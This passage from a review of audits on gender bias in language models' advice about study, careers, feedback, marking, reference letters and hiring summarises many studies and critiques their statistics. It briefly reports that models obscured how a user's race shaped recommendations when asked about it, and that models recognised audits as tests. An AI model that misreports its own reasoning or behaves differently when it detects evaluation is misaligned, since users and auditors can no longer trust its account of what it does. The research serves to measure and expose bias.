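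They also analysed the models' reasons for their rankings. The reasons for recommending a major contained more emotional language and more references to helping others when the student was female. When the student was male, such references were more common in the reasons for placing a major last. This fits the proposed explanation, but a model's stated reasons can be unreliable, as Kotek and colleagues found. A better test would include each student's score on an empathy test in the prompt. If the gap between male and female students with the same score disappeared, the belief about empathy would be a plausible cause. If the gap remained, the model would be linking gender with the field in some other way.

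### Students who give their background

Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, gave models a little more information, using 360 profiles of final-year undergraduates that combined 40 nationalities, three economic backgrounds and three gender labels (male, female and transgender). Each student asked for three universities, with master's programmes, where they had a good chance of acceptance. The researchers sent each request ten times to three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B.

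The models recommended engineering and computer science more often to men, and social sciences and development studies more often to women. They disproportionately recommended gender studies and social work to transgender students. Because "transgender" was an alternative to male and female in the study, advice to trans women cannot be distinguished from advice to trans men.

Another version of the prompt described a student with a strong record in a named field and excellent internships. When that field was engineering, women and transgender students still received many suggestions in social policy, even though a student's degree is much better evidence of what she could study next than her gender.

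The researchers also measured how well the programmes matched the student's interests. They divided the number of subject areas that the student and the programmes had in common by the number that appeared in either. If an engineering student is offered programmes in engineering and social science, the score is 1/2.

| Student | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
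| Female | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Transgender | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

All three models' recommendations matched men's interests best. Gender made little difference to the prestige of the recommended universities, since men's and women's average scores differed by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Economic background made much more difference, with Mistral's prestige score at 0.96 for students from a "high-class" background and 0.57 for those from a "low-class" one. In these models, gender therefore mainly affected the subject, while class mainly affected the rank of the university. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters are weak by current standards, and a larger model's recommendations might depend more on the student's engineering degree.

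#### Similar jobs, different adjectives

One small audit of a stronger model found no significant gap in the recommendations themselves. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, tested GPT-5 through the ChatGPT website in August and September 2025. They wrote 24 profiles of Italian graduates under 35, half of them women. Each profile gave the person's gender, age, amount of experience and broad field of experience (cognitive, socio-relational or technical). They asked GPT-5 to suggest one job and one industry for each person and to describe the person in three adjectives. They ran each profile three times, for 36 answers per gender.

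Neither the jobs (*p* = 0.27) nor the industries (*p* = 0.38) differed significantly between men and women. GPT-5 suggested jobs in human resources to women five times and to men once, and jobs in operations or manufacturing to men six times and to women three times. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the study could also have missed a real gap. Even if a model suggested some kind of job to 10% of men and nearly 40% of women, a simple comparison of 36 answers for each gender would have only an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

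The adjectives did differ (*p* = 0.002). Of the 108 adjectives for women, 27 were relational or emotional, such as "empathetic" and "supportive", compared with 11 of the 108 for men. Men received more adjectives about leadership (25 against 13), such as "influential", and about reliability (37 against 21), such as "determined". The *p*-value is probably too low, because the test treats all 216 adjectives as independent although three came from each answer and nine from each profile.

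The model could base its job suggestion on the person's field and experience, but it had almost no information about their character and may have used gender to fill the gap. There were also three times as many adjectives as jobs, which gave the comparison of adjectives more statistical power. Under either explanation, a model could suggest the same job to Emily and Jack but describe only Emily as supportive. That description could matter if a teacher or careers adviser copied it into a reference.

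### Advice on negotiating a job offer

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), the largest and most recent of these audits, examines a later decision. It collected 86,000 answers about what professionals should ask for when they negotiate a job offer. An earlier audit of five models had already found a gap in salary advice (reported in The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds*, 2025). The 2026 audit also covered other terms of the offer, such as working hours, company shares and parental leave.

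One audit began with 6,000 open-ended requests from candidates who were identical except for their stated gender, their age (35 or 45) and their field (marketing, IT management or consulting). The recommended salaries were $2,408 higher for men on average. Advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support, while advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement. These percentages do not measure how often either topic came up.

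In the second, more controlled experiment, the researchers signalled gender only through first names and pronouns, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They asked four models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini) for a target salary and a ranking of 25 terms of employment. All four recommended higher salaries for men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. An average across such different models depends heavily on which ones the researchers included.

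For the terms of employment, the table gives the odds that a term ranked higher for women than for men.

| Prioritised more for women | Odds ratio | Prioritised more for men | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | Shares or stock options | 0.61 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | Severance package | 0.73 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | Salary increases | 0.75 |

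Of the 25 terms, only wellness programmes showed no statistically significant difference. But with 80,000 answers, even very small differences are significant, so the odds ratios are more informative than the number of significant terms. If a term had a 50% chance of ranking in the top half for a man, it would have a 70% chance for a woman with an odds ratio of 2.32, and a 43% chance with an odds ratio of 0.75.

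The researchers then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or a traditional caregiver. The more strongly people associated a term with a caregiver, the more all four models tended to prioritise it for women (overall rank correlation 0.71). The studies of word vectors and pronouns also found that models' associations followed people's beliefs about occupations.

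This pattern would be easy to miss in practice. Each recommendation is reasonable in itself, and many people of either gender want flexible hours. A woman who receives the advice cannot see what the same model would have told a man with her CV, whereas an employer can compare the terms it has offered to all its staff.

The candidates were experienced professionals, so the size of the gap may not apply to graduates choosing a first job, and is even less likely to apply to students choosing a degree. None of the audits described here included a model released in the second half of 2026, but GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both widely used models from earlier that year, still gave gendered advice.

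### Is it bias or personalisation?

People often want advice that fits them, and men and women differ on average in what they choose. A defender of these models could therefore argue that recommending psychology more often to women is a sensible guess about what they would like. Benedetto and colleagues define bias as different recommendations based solely on characteristics unrelated to a student's interests or abilities. The defender would reply that gender is statistically related to interests, so the definition assumes the point in dispute.

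Born and colleagues reject this defence. Their candidates had said nothing about children, working hours or what they wanted from a job, and applying a group average to such a person is statistical discrimination even if the average is accurate. They add that preferences depend partly on circumstances, citing research in which men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms became more alike once people were reminded of the long-term cost in pay.

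The bookshop comparison also fails because a customer's purchases are evidence about that customer, while a feminine word ending is evidence only about a group. With so little information, even the best guess will often be wrong. Suppose 40% of undecided girls would be happiest in social science and 35% in engineering, while the figures for boys are 30% and 45%. A model that always puts the group's most common favourite first will recommend social science to every girl and engineering to every boy, and will be wrong about 60% of the girls and 55% of the boys. The model's advice will also differ by 100 percentage points between girls and boys, although their preferences for each field differ by only 10.

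A chatbot can usually avoid this guess by including both subjects in a list of five or by asking the student what she enjoys. The defence would be stronger if the model could make only one suggestion and could not ask a question, as with an advertisement.

The defence is weakest for salaries, since few people would prefer to be paid less for the same job on the same terms. A model might recommend a lower target to a woman because it predicts that employers will offer her less, but if she follows the advice, she helps make the prediction true.

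Personalisation would also be easier to accept if users knew about it. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, studied recommendations to users from four American racial groups. The models gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their identity or revealed it unintentionally, and the models' answers obscured this influence when users asked about it. The study did not test gender. If models do the same with gender, a student who asks "Did you suggest nursing because I'm a girl?" may not get a reliable answer.

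None of the audits measured what real male and female students wanted, so none can show whether the gaps in advice are larger or smaller than the gaps in preferences. Finding out whether students act on the advice requires experiments with people.

### Short questions and detailed ones

Most of these audits used prompts that reveal almost nothing about the student except gender. This isolates the effect of gender, but it may overstate the gap for a student who also describes her marks, favourite subjects and the jobs she has enjoyed. In the weighted average, the gap between two students who differ only in gender shrinks as individual evidence gains weight. Benedetto and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to test whether a student's stated preferences outweigh the effect of gender.

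The evidence is mixed. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model wrote career essays about people from short biographies. When its instructions did not mention gender stereotypes, it did not choose different kinds of occupation for men and women, and it favoured stereotypically male ones for both. Given the graduates' field and experience, GPT-5 suggested similar jobs to men and women, although that study was small. But the small models tested by Shailya and colleagues still suggested social policy to women with strong engineering records. These studies used different models and tasks as well as different amounts of detail, so they cannot isolate the effect of detail. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk et al., 2026) did isolate it by describing the same student at nine levels of detail, but it asked for a counsellor's judgements about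 pupils, which the next section covers.

Short prompts are still realistic. Students who already know they love chemistry have less need to ask a chatbot what to study, and if they do ask, they can easily mention chemistry. Students with no idea where to start are more likely to send something close to the Italian prompt. If detail does reduce the gap, undecided students will receive the most stereotyped advice, and they may also be the most open to suggestion.

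## Audits of judgements about students: placement, feedback, letters and admissions

When a student asks a model for advice, the answer names a field, so an auditor can check whether the model suggests nursing to girls and engineering to boys. A teacher who asks about a pupil usually gets a rating, a comment or a mark. Most audits of these judgements mention no subject or occupation, so they can show that a model favours girls or boys in general, but not whether it favours each gender in the fields where that gender is already the majority.

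### Counselling and course placement

Adamczyk et al. tested how models judge pupils in ten situations school counsellors deal with, such as course placement, selection for gifted programmes and discipline. They wrote 900 vignettes, ten for each situation at each of nine levels of detail. The shortest state only that a student is being evaluated. Others add vague praise or criticism, or concrete figures such as a grade average of 2.8 out of 4 and 88% attendance.

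Each of the 900 vignettes had 15 versions, one about "a student" and 14 with a label such as "low-income" or "Hispanic female". Six models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini Flash 3.5, took the role of an experienced counsellor and answered three multiple-choice questions about each version, for a total of 243,000 answers.

The researchers converted the answers to scores from 1 to 4. For course placement, 1 meant remedial classes and 4 meant honours classes. They measured bias as the average score with a label minus the average score for "a student". In the six situations where answers to the three questions were consistent enough to combine, they tested 756 differences and found 111 (14.7%) significant.

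Social class had the largest effects. When models judged plans for life after school and were given only the label, low-income students scored 0.59 points below "a student" and affluent students 0.39 points above. The direction may depend on the models and the task. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) found that four open models favoured low-income applicants for college admission, even after accounting for academic performance.

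#### The effect of detail

The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures. A weighted average of individual evidence and the group average predicts this difference, since concrete figures deserve more weight than vague remarks.

The scale's upper limit could explain part of the fall in bias, because a label can't raise the score of a pupil with a grade average of 3.8 if every such pupil already gets the top score. But for social class, bias fell from 0.31 to 0.08 when the figures described an average pupil, whose score could rise or fall.

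Detail did not always remove the differences. DeepSeek Reasoner still scored labelled students 0.29 points above "a student" when given average figures for both. The models also rated whether a pupil's difficulties came from lack of effort or from outside circumstances. Compared with "a student", they attributed immigrant pupils' difficulties to lack of effort more when given vague praise, by 0.25 points, but less when given average figures, by 0.30 points.

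#### What the labels show about girls and boys

Adamczyk et al. included gender only in combination with race, using eight labels from "African American female" to "White male". They compared each label with "a student" and did not test for differences between girls and boys of the same race.

Where the researchers discuss both boys and girls, the difference is small. In the scenario about a meeting with parents, Asian boys scored 0.46 points above "a student" and Asian girls 0.51. Each figure is an average of 180 answers. The smallest significant effect the researchers cite for one group in one of the six scenarios is 0.28, so a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2 showed no significant overall bias for any of the eight labels.

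Other results concern only one gender. African American girls scored 0.37 points above "a student" in college counselling, and Hispanic boys scored 0.36 below it in decisions about extracurricular activities and 0.28 below it in selection for gifted programmes. These results are weak evidence that the models favoured girls. If African American boys had scored 0.25 above "a student" in college counselling, for example, the girls' result might have been significant and the boys' not, even though they differed by only 0.12.

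"A student" is also an odd baseline. When the description was vaguely negative, nearly every labelled group scored higher than the unlabelled student, including African American boys, who scored 0.56 points higher for gifted programmes. A positive score for girls therefore does not mean they did better than boys.

Averaging the difference between girls and boys over the four racial groups would give a better estimate, and the researchers have published the necessary data. But this would still measure only the effect of gender in general, because the question about honours classes does not distinguish mathematics from literature, and the one about future careers uses a scale of status, from "service industry" to "professional career".

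### Feedback on essays

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3 to comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders. For each essay, the researchers added "The student is female" to one prompt and "The student is male" to another, then looked for words that were reliably more common in one set of comments than in the other.

Comments for girls more often contained "love", "empathy", "respectful" and "appreciate", while comments for boys more often contained "specific", "explain", "example" and "data". GPT-3.5 suggested that the writer of an essay about community service mention how volunteering benefits "girls like us".

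To measure the effect, the researchers listed the 20 words most typical of comments for girls. Excluding very common words and words tied to the essay topic, these made up 6.1% of the words in comments when the prompt gave no gender. The share rose by 0.6 percentage points for girls and fell by 0.4 for boys, a difference of about one word in a hundred. This may overestimate the difference in new feedback, because the researchers chose the words using these same comments. The label "unmotivated" had a much larger effect, raising the share of words on its own list by 4.3 points. Names had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels.

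#### Comparing comments as vectors

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, compared whole comments instead of looking for particular words. They told six models that an essay came from John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school. They converted each of the models' comments into a vector of 3,072 numbers and measured the distance between comments on the same essay. To check whether a distance was larger than chance would produce, they shuffled the comments between the groups 5,000 times and measured again each time.

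The table gives the size of the effect in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Model | John and Emily | John and Alex | Emily and Alex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.19 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

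The information about the student clearly affected the comments from three models, but not those from three others. A distance between the comments' vectors does not show that the advice differed, because "Well done, Emily" and "Well done, John" also have different vectors, and the researchers do not report removing names from the comments. Comments for Alex were about as far from the other two sets as those two sets were from each other, as one would expect if the models simply addressed students by name. The type of school also changed with the name, so its effect cannot be separated from that of gender.

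In a second experiment, the researchers changed gendered words in the essays, such as "he" to "she" and "cowboys" to "cowgirls", and gave no information about the student in the prompt. In all six models, the comments changed measurably when female words replaced male ones (effects of 0.26 to 0.29), but not when male words replaced female ones.

Du and colleagues see this asymmetry as a sign of gender bias. Differences between the essays could also explain it, because each direction of the swap used a different set of 300. The swaps could also have affected the feedback by introducing errors. For example, several essays discuss the Seagoing Cowboys, men who delivered livestock after the Second World War, and changing the name to "Seagoing Cowgirls" would make those essays inaccurate. The swapped words included some occupations, but also pronouns and family terms, so the experiment cannot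 isolate an association between gender and occupation.

#### Suggestions and orders

Du and colleagues also examined whether the comments were autonomy-supportive, leaving the choice to the student ("you could explore"), or controlling, telling the student what to do ("you must"). GPT-4o mini's comments to Emily included "Avoid overly complex sentences", while its comments to John included phrases such as "If you're interested in this". If girls regularly got orders where boys got suggestions, the girls might come to see themselves as less capable of making their own decisions.

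The contrast is much smaller in the counts than in the quotations. GPT-4o mini's score for autonomy-supportive language was 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender was not stated. These figures come from samples of 50 comments, which the researchers took from groups of comments that already differed.

Tan and colleagues' word lists show the opposite pattern. "Consider" and "may", which leave the choice to the student, were more typical of comments for girls, while "try", "explain" and "proofread" were more typical of comments for boys. Both studies found that models write to girls in a warmer and more personal tone, so that finding is better supported than the claim that models give girls more orders.

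Both results concern gender in general. The emphasis on empathy resembles the stereotype that Dai and colleagues found in advice about university majors, but neither feedback study tested whether comments steer girls towards particular subjects.

### Marks

A model could write more warmly to girls and still give them the same marks. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, had GPT-4o mark about 5,200 essays by American middle and high school students on a scale from 1 to 6. Average marks for girls and boys differed by 0.078 standard deviations. If marks followed a bell curve, a random student of the higher-scoring gender would outscore one of the other gender about 52% of the time. Human markers' scores led to the same conclusion about gender.

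GPT-4o differed from the human markers mainly in the spread of its marks. It gave more 3s and 4s than they did and never gave a 6. This is unfair to the best writers of either gender, and if most of them were girls, girls would lose more marks than boys.

Similar average marks for girls and boys do not prove that marking is fair. If the girls had written better essays, equal marks would mean that the model had undermarked them. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by comparing GPT-4o's marks with those of trained human raters on 5,592 essays covering six topics. Agreement was moderate, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

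The model's errors hardly depended on gender. Most of the tests found no significant difference, and the significant differences were close to zero. Errors were on average about 0.06 points larger for girls on the six-point scale. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Yancey and colleagues in which GPT-4's scoring bias did not vary significantly with gender.

One possible reason is that the essays revealed little about gender. In a separate session, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to guess each writer's gender and allowed it to answer "uncertain". It guessed for only 8% of essays, but 92% of those guesses were right. On two topics, its marking errors for boys were about 0.4 points higher when it had identified their gender correctly. But it had correctly identified the gender of only about 31 writers on one topic and 44 on the other, and the effect was near zero across all six topics.

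The same analysis did find a difference for students' first language, which GPT-4o guessed for nearly every essay. When it correctly identified a student as a non-native speaker, its marking errors increased by 0.5 points. The method can therefore detect a bias of that size, which makes the null result for gender more convincing.

However, both studies use human marks as the standard, so a model that copied a human preference for one gender would appear to make no gender-related errors. Both also gave GPT-4o only the essay, so they cannot show what happens when a teacher includes the pupil's name. A bias tied to occupations might also not affect marks for essays about mobile phones at school. A better test would put girls' and boys' names on the same physics report and the same essay about childcare, and compare the marks.

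### Recommendation letters

*"Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model"* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study of letters written by language models, found gender bias in reference letters from ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model. Both models are now far out of date. As the title suggests, the study contrasted communal with agentic language, so it concerned character more than occupation.

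People also write letters that differ by the applicant's gender, and a model that screens applications may read them. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to predict an applicant's gender from such letters. They used 8,992 letters for applicants to a US training programme in anaesthesiology, 69% of them for men.

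With names removed but pronouns left in, the smallest model, DistilBERT, was right 99.9% of the time. The researchers then changed every explicitly male word to its female equivalent, so that every applicant became "she", and trained the models again. DistilBERT's accuracy fell to 63.3%. (The abstract gives a figure of up to 68%.)

Alexander and colleagues describe 63% accuracy as well above chance, but a program that always answered "male" would be right 69% of the time. The letters still contained some information about gender. DistilBERT labelled 40% of the women's letters "female", compared with 26% of the men's, and with about 900 letters in the test, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But when it labelled a letter "female", it was right only 41% of the time, so the signal is weak.

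#### Which words gave gender away

The researchers identified gender-revealing words by estimating how much each word influenced a model's prediction and by looking for words that were more distinctive of women's or men's letters. Words that made a prediction of "female" more likely included "humanitarian", "delightful", "wonderful" and "children", while "military", "combat", "respectful" and "humble" made "male" more likely.

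Some of these words may reflect how writers see women and men, but others probably describe what applicants had done. A letter for an applicant who served in the army will mention the military, whatever the writer thinks about gender.

The letters only partly fit the stereotype of agentic men and communal women. Consistent with the stereotype, "compassionate" and "warm" were more distinctive of women's letters, but so were "outstanding", "research" and "leadership", and "humble" was more distinctive of men's. The two methods gave conflicting results for "leadership". It was slightly more distinctive of women's letters, yet hiding it changed DistilBERT's prediction from male to female three times as often as the reverse, which suggests that the model treated it as a sign of a man.

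The letters offer slight evidence of an association between gender and field of work. "Pediatric" was more distinctive of letters about women, while "critical" and "internal", which may refer to critical care and internal medicine, were more distinctive of letters about men. But all the applicants wanted to train in the same specialty, so the study cannot test whether writers describe women differently depending on the occupation the women apply to.

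#### What removing the words achieved

The researchers then hid the most revealing nouns, verbs and adjectives and trained the models once more. The table shows their accuracy.

| Version of the letters | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male words changed to female | 63.3% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| Words that influenced predictions also hidden | 59.7% | 58.5% | 69.0% |
| Words distinctive of each gender also hidden | 61.0% | 55.5% | 68.5% |

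Accuracy fell by two to six percentage points for DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Llama 2's rose, but only because it began to answer "male" for nearly every letter and so no longer distinguished women from men. The researchers did not test whether hiding the same number of random words would also reduce accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from removing gender cues and how much from damaging the text.

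Hiding words also has drawbacks. An applicant who ran a children's clinic would lose credit for it, and the remaining text can be hard for a person to read. Alexander and colleagues did not know which applicants the programme had accepted, so their study shows that letters contain traces of gender, but it does not show that those traces affect admission.

### Admissions

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) is a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank. In its tests, twenty models had to choose between a man and a woman in 12 situations where being chosen benefits the candidate, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a place at an elite university. For university admission, the models compared two application letters, each with a name and a stated gender at the top.

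Every pair of letters appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time. A model that judges only the letters chooses the better one both times, and so chooses one woman and one man. Women's share of all choices exceeds 50% only if the model chooses the woman both times more often than it chooses the man both times.

The models chose the woman in 56.4% of nearly 24,000 choices, so the share of pairs in which they chose the woman both times was 12.8 percentage points higher than the share in which they chose the man both times. Most of the 20 models significantly favoured women. The combined results also significantly favoured women in 10 of the 12 situations, including university admission, and the two exceptions were both medical. The 56.4% is an average over all 12 situations and is not specific to admission.

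Removing the stated gender but keeping the names reduced women's share to 54.1%, eliminating about a third of their advantage. The names probably account for most of the rest, since everything else was the same for both genders. A university that deleted only the gender field from its application forms would therefore leave much of this effect in place.

The advantage disappeared when being chosen was bad for the candidate, as in a layoff or an eviction. Men made up 51.3% of those chosen in these cases. One of these decisions was which of two children was mainly to blame for a conflict at school, and it showed no significant difference between boys and girls.

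The order of the candidates mattered slightly more than their gender. In the favourable situations, models chose the first candidate 57.2% of the time. Order can't explain the preference for women, because each gender came first equally often, but it shows that irrelevant features can affect a forced choice. Rozado notes that an earlier study of résumés found results closer to equal when models assessed candidates one at a time.

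In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests, and being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference. The models also nearly always identified obvious audits as tests, so their answers may not show how they would treat real applicants.

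Another limitation of Rozado's experiment is that language models wrote all the application letters, and real letters by women and men may differ in ways that these do not. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes a more realistic method, in which a model turns real applicants' essays, recommendation letters and CVs into male, female and gender-neutral versions.

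Other evidence suggests that a preference for women can exist alongside traditional stereotypes. *FairCoder*, a 2025 study that tests models through programming tasks, reports that most models favoured female candidates for college admission. In another task, the models consistently associated leadership and rationality with men, and sympathy and nurturing with women.

Rozado's university scenario did not compare degree subjects, so it measures only an overall gender preference. Models could favour women on average and still disadvantage them in engineering.

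## Audits of hiring models and why their averages disagree

Audits of hiring are much larger than those in education, and many compare occupations. Their results directly contradict each other on whether language models favour men or women.

### Opposite results from large audits

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave several mid-sized open models 332,044 real job advertisements from India and asked them to choose between an equally qualified man and woman to interview for each job. Most models tended to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs. Women's callback rates were lower in male-dominated occupations and higher in those associated with women.

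In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues had five models score résumés, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar résumés, but gave Black men lower scores. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), women had the advantage in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between pairs of CVs for jobs in 70 professions, swapping the male and female names between the CVs. Nearly all the models chose the female name more often.

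The task format cannot explain why these results differ in direction, because both Rozado's study and the Indian study by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi made models choose between a man and a woman. The format may affect the size of the results, since the preference for women in Rozado's study was not apparent when the models judged résumés one at a time. The two studies also used different models and gave them different information. Rozado's models compared two CVs, whereas the models in the Indian study had only an advertisement and the statement that the candidates were equally qualified. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), an audit set in Japan, suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the advertisements.

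Audit results also depend on what the model is asked to do. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) changed only the name on a résumé and found that a model was more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for them. Audits of hiring and pay could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### A study of résumé writing and screening

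*Automating inequality?*, which a team from Bocconi University in Milan published in PNAS on 16 November 2026, describes a two-stage experiment. Six models first wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, with the candidate's gender assigned at random. Models then scored the résumés and recommended salaries. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, identifies the six as Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek 3.2.

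#### The writing stage

The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, and trained a classifier to predict from the remaining words whether a model had written the résumé for a man or a woman. It was right 81% of the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers were right 66% to 68% of the time on real biographies without such cues. The texts and classifiers differ too much for a strict comparison, but when a model invents a career for "a woman", it may well be more stereotyped than the careers of real women. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that the 81% figure does not measure how often an employer could identify a real applicant's gender.

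#### The screening stage

In occupations where women hold no more than 10% of the jobs, women's scores were about 2.7% lower than men's. In occupations where women hold more than 80%, their scores were higher than men's by about the same amount. Across all 98 occupations, the average gap was close to zero.

The researchers also separated the effect of the wording from that of the gender label by having a model score the same résumé twice, once labelled as a man's and once as a woman's. Suppose a résumé written for a man scores 80 with a male label and 79 with a female one, so the female label lowers the score by one point. If a résumé written for a woman scores 77.8 with the female label, its wording lowers the score by another 1.2 points. (These figures are invented, but the total loss is 2.7%.) The study found both effects, so a woman could lose points both when a model wrote her résumé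 and when a model scored it.

In a hiring simulation, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screen in occupations that were less than 10% female.

#### Pay

When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the models recommended 1.6% lower pay for women on average, or about $79 a month less on a salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations where the real pay gap is especially large. Unlike the gender differences in scores, the differences in recommended pay did not average out to zero. Born and colleagues' audit of negotiation advice also found lower figures for women.

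The result depended partly on the gender cue. When the researchers replaced the explicit label with a male or female name, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT-5.4 tended to do the opposite.

#### Telling the model to be fair

An instruction to be gender-neutral had almost no effect. According to SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), an instruction to favour women raised their scores by more than 20%, over seven times the original penalty. Their scores rose in every occupation, including those where women already had an advantage. An employer who used the second instruction to help female mechanics would therefore put male nurses at a much greater disadvantage than before.

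The models wrote less stereotyped résumés when given detailed information about a candidate's education and experience, presumably because they had less to invent, but the scoring was still biased. In Adamczyk et al.'s audit of school counselling, by contrast, concrete figures reduced the bias in judgements. The scoring result is closer to that of Wang and colleagues, who found that the gap in most models did not depend on the length of the CV.

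The experiments were in English and simulated screening instead of following real applicants, so the 4.8 points are not an estimate of how many women have lost interviews.

### How opposite gaps cancel

Suppose a model screens equally good men and women for two occupations, with these results:

| Occupation | Men selected | Women selected | Gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 30% | 25% | −5 points |
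| Nursing | 25% | 30% | +5 points |
| Average | 27.5% | 27.5% | 0 |

The zero in the bottom row depends on giving the two occupations equal weight. If 80% of the test vacancies are in engineering, the average gap is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3 points, and the auditor reports a bias against women. If 80% are in nursing, the same model has an average gap of +3 points, and the auditor reports a bias against men.

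Statistics on real applicants can also hide the problem. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply for engineering jobs, and 100 men and 900 women apply for nursing jobs. The model selects 270 men and 25 women for engineering, and 25 men and 270 women for nursing. It selects 29.5% of each gender overall, yet it makes both occupations more segregated. Women make up 10% of the engineering applicants but only 8.5% of those selected, and the same is true of men in nursing.

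#### Two kinds of preference

A model can also prefer one gender in general. A simple way to describe both tendencies is:

gap in an occupation = *a* + *b* × (women's share of the occupation − 0.5)

Here *a* is the general preference for women, and *b* measures how strongly the gap depends on the occupation's gender balance. If engineering is 10% female and nursing is 90% female, the table corresponds to *a* = 0 and *b* = 12.5.

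If further training made the model more favourable to women in every occupation, raising *a* to 6 and leaving *b* unchanged, the gaps would become +1 point in engineering and +11 in nursing. Women would then have the advantage in both, but the stereotype would be as strong as before. With *a* = −6, men would have the advantage in both, by 11 points in engineering and 1 point in nursing. A model that favours women in every occupation can therefore still have an occupational stereotype. To test for one, an auditor has to compare the size of the advantage across occupations.

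Newer models' stories showed the same combination of more women overall and a persistent stereotype.

### How much of the conflict this explains

The opposite gaps in the Bocconi study show how an average can be near zero, or change sign with the choice of occupations. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, told SMC España that these gaps explain why earlier audits contradicted one another. If that were the whole explanation, every audit should find women at a disadvantage in male-dominated jobs, but some found them at an advantage.

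| Study | Overall result | In male-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Most models favoured men | Lower callback rates for women |
| An and colleagues | Favoured women | Favoured women |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | Favoured women | Favoured women (construction) |
| Bocconi study | Close to zero | Favoured men |

The choice of occupations does not easily explain the construction result. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* notes that Wang and colleagues found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o significantly biased against men in all three industries they tested. In the formula, these models had a positive *a* large enough to outweigh any stereotype. The models in the Bocconi study had an average *a* near zero, and most of those in the Indian study probably had a negative one. So the audits disagree partly because either the models had different general preferences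 or the tasks brought out different ones.

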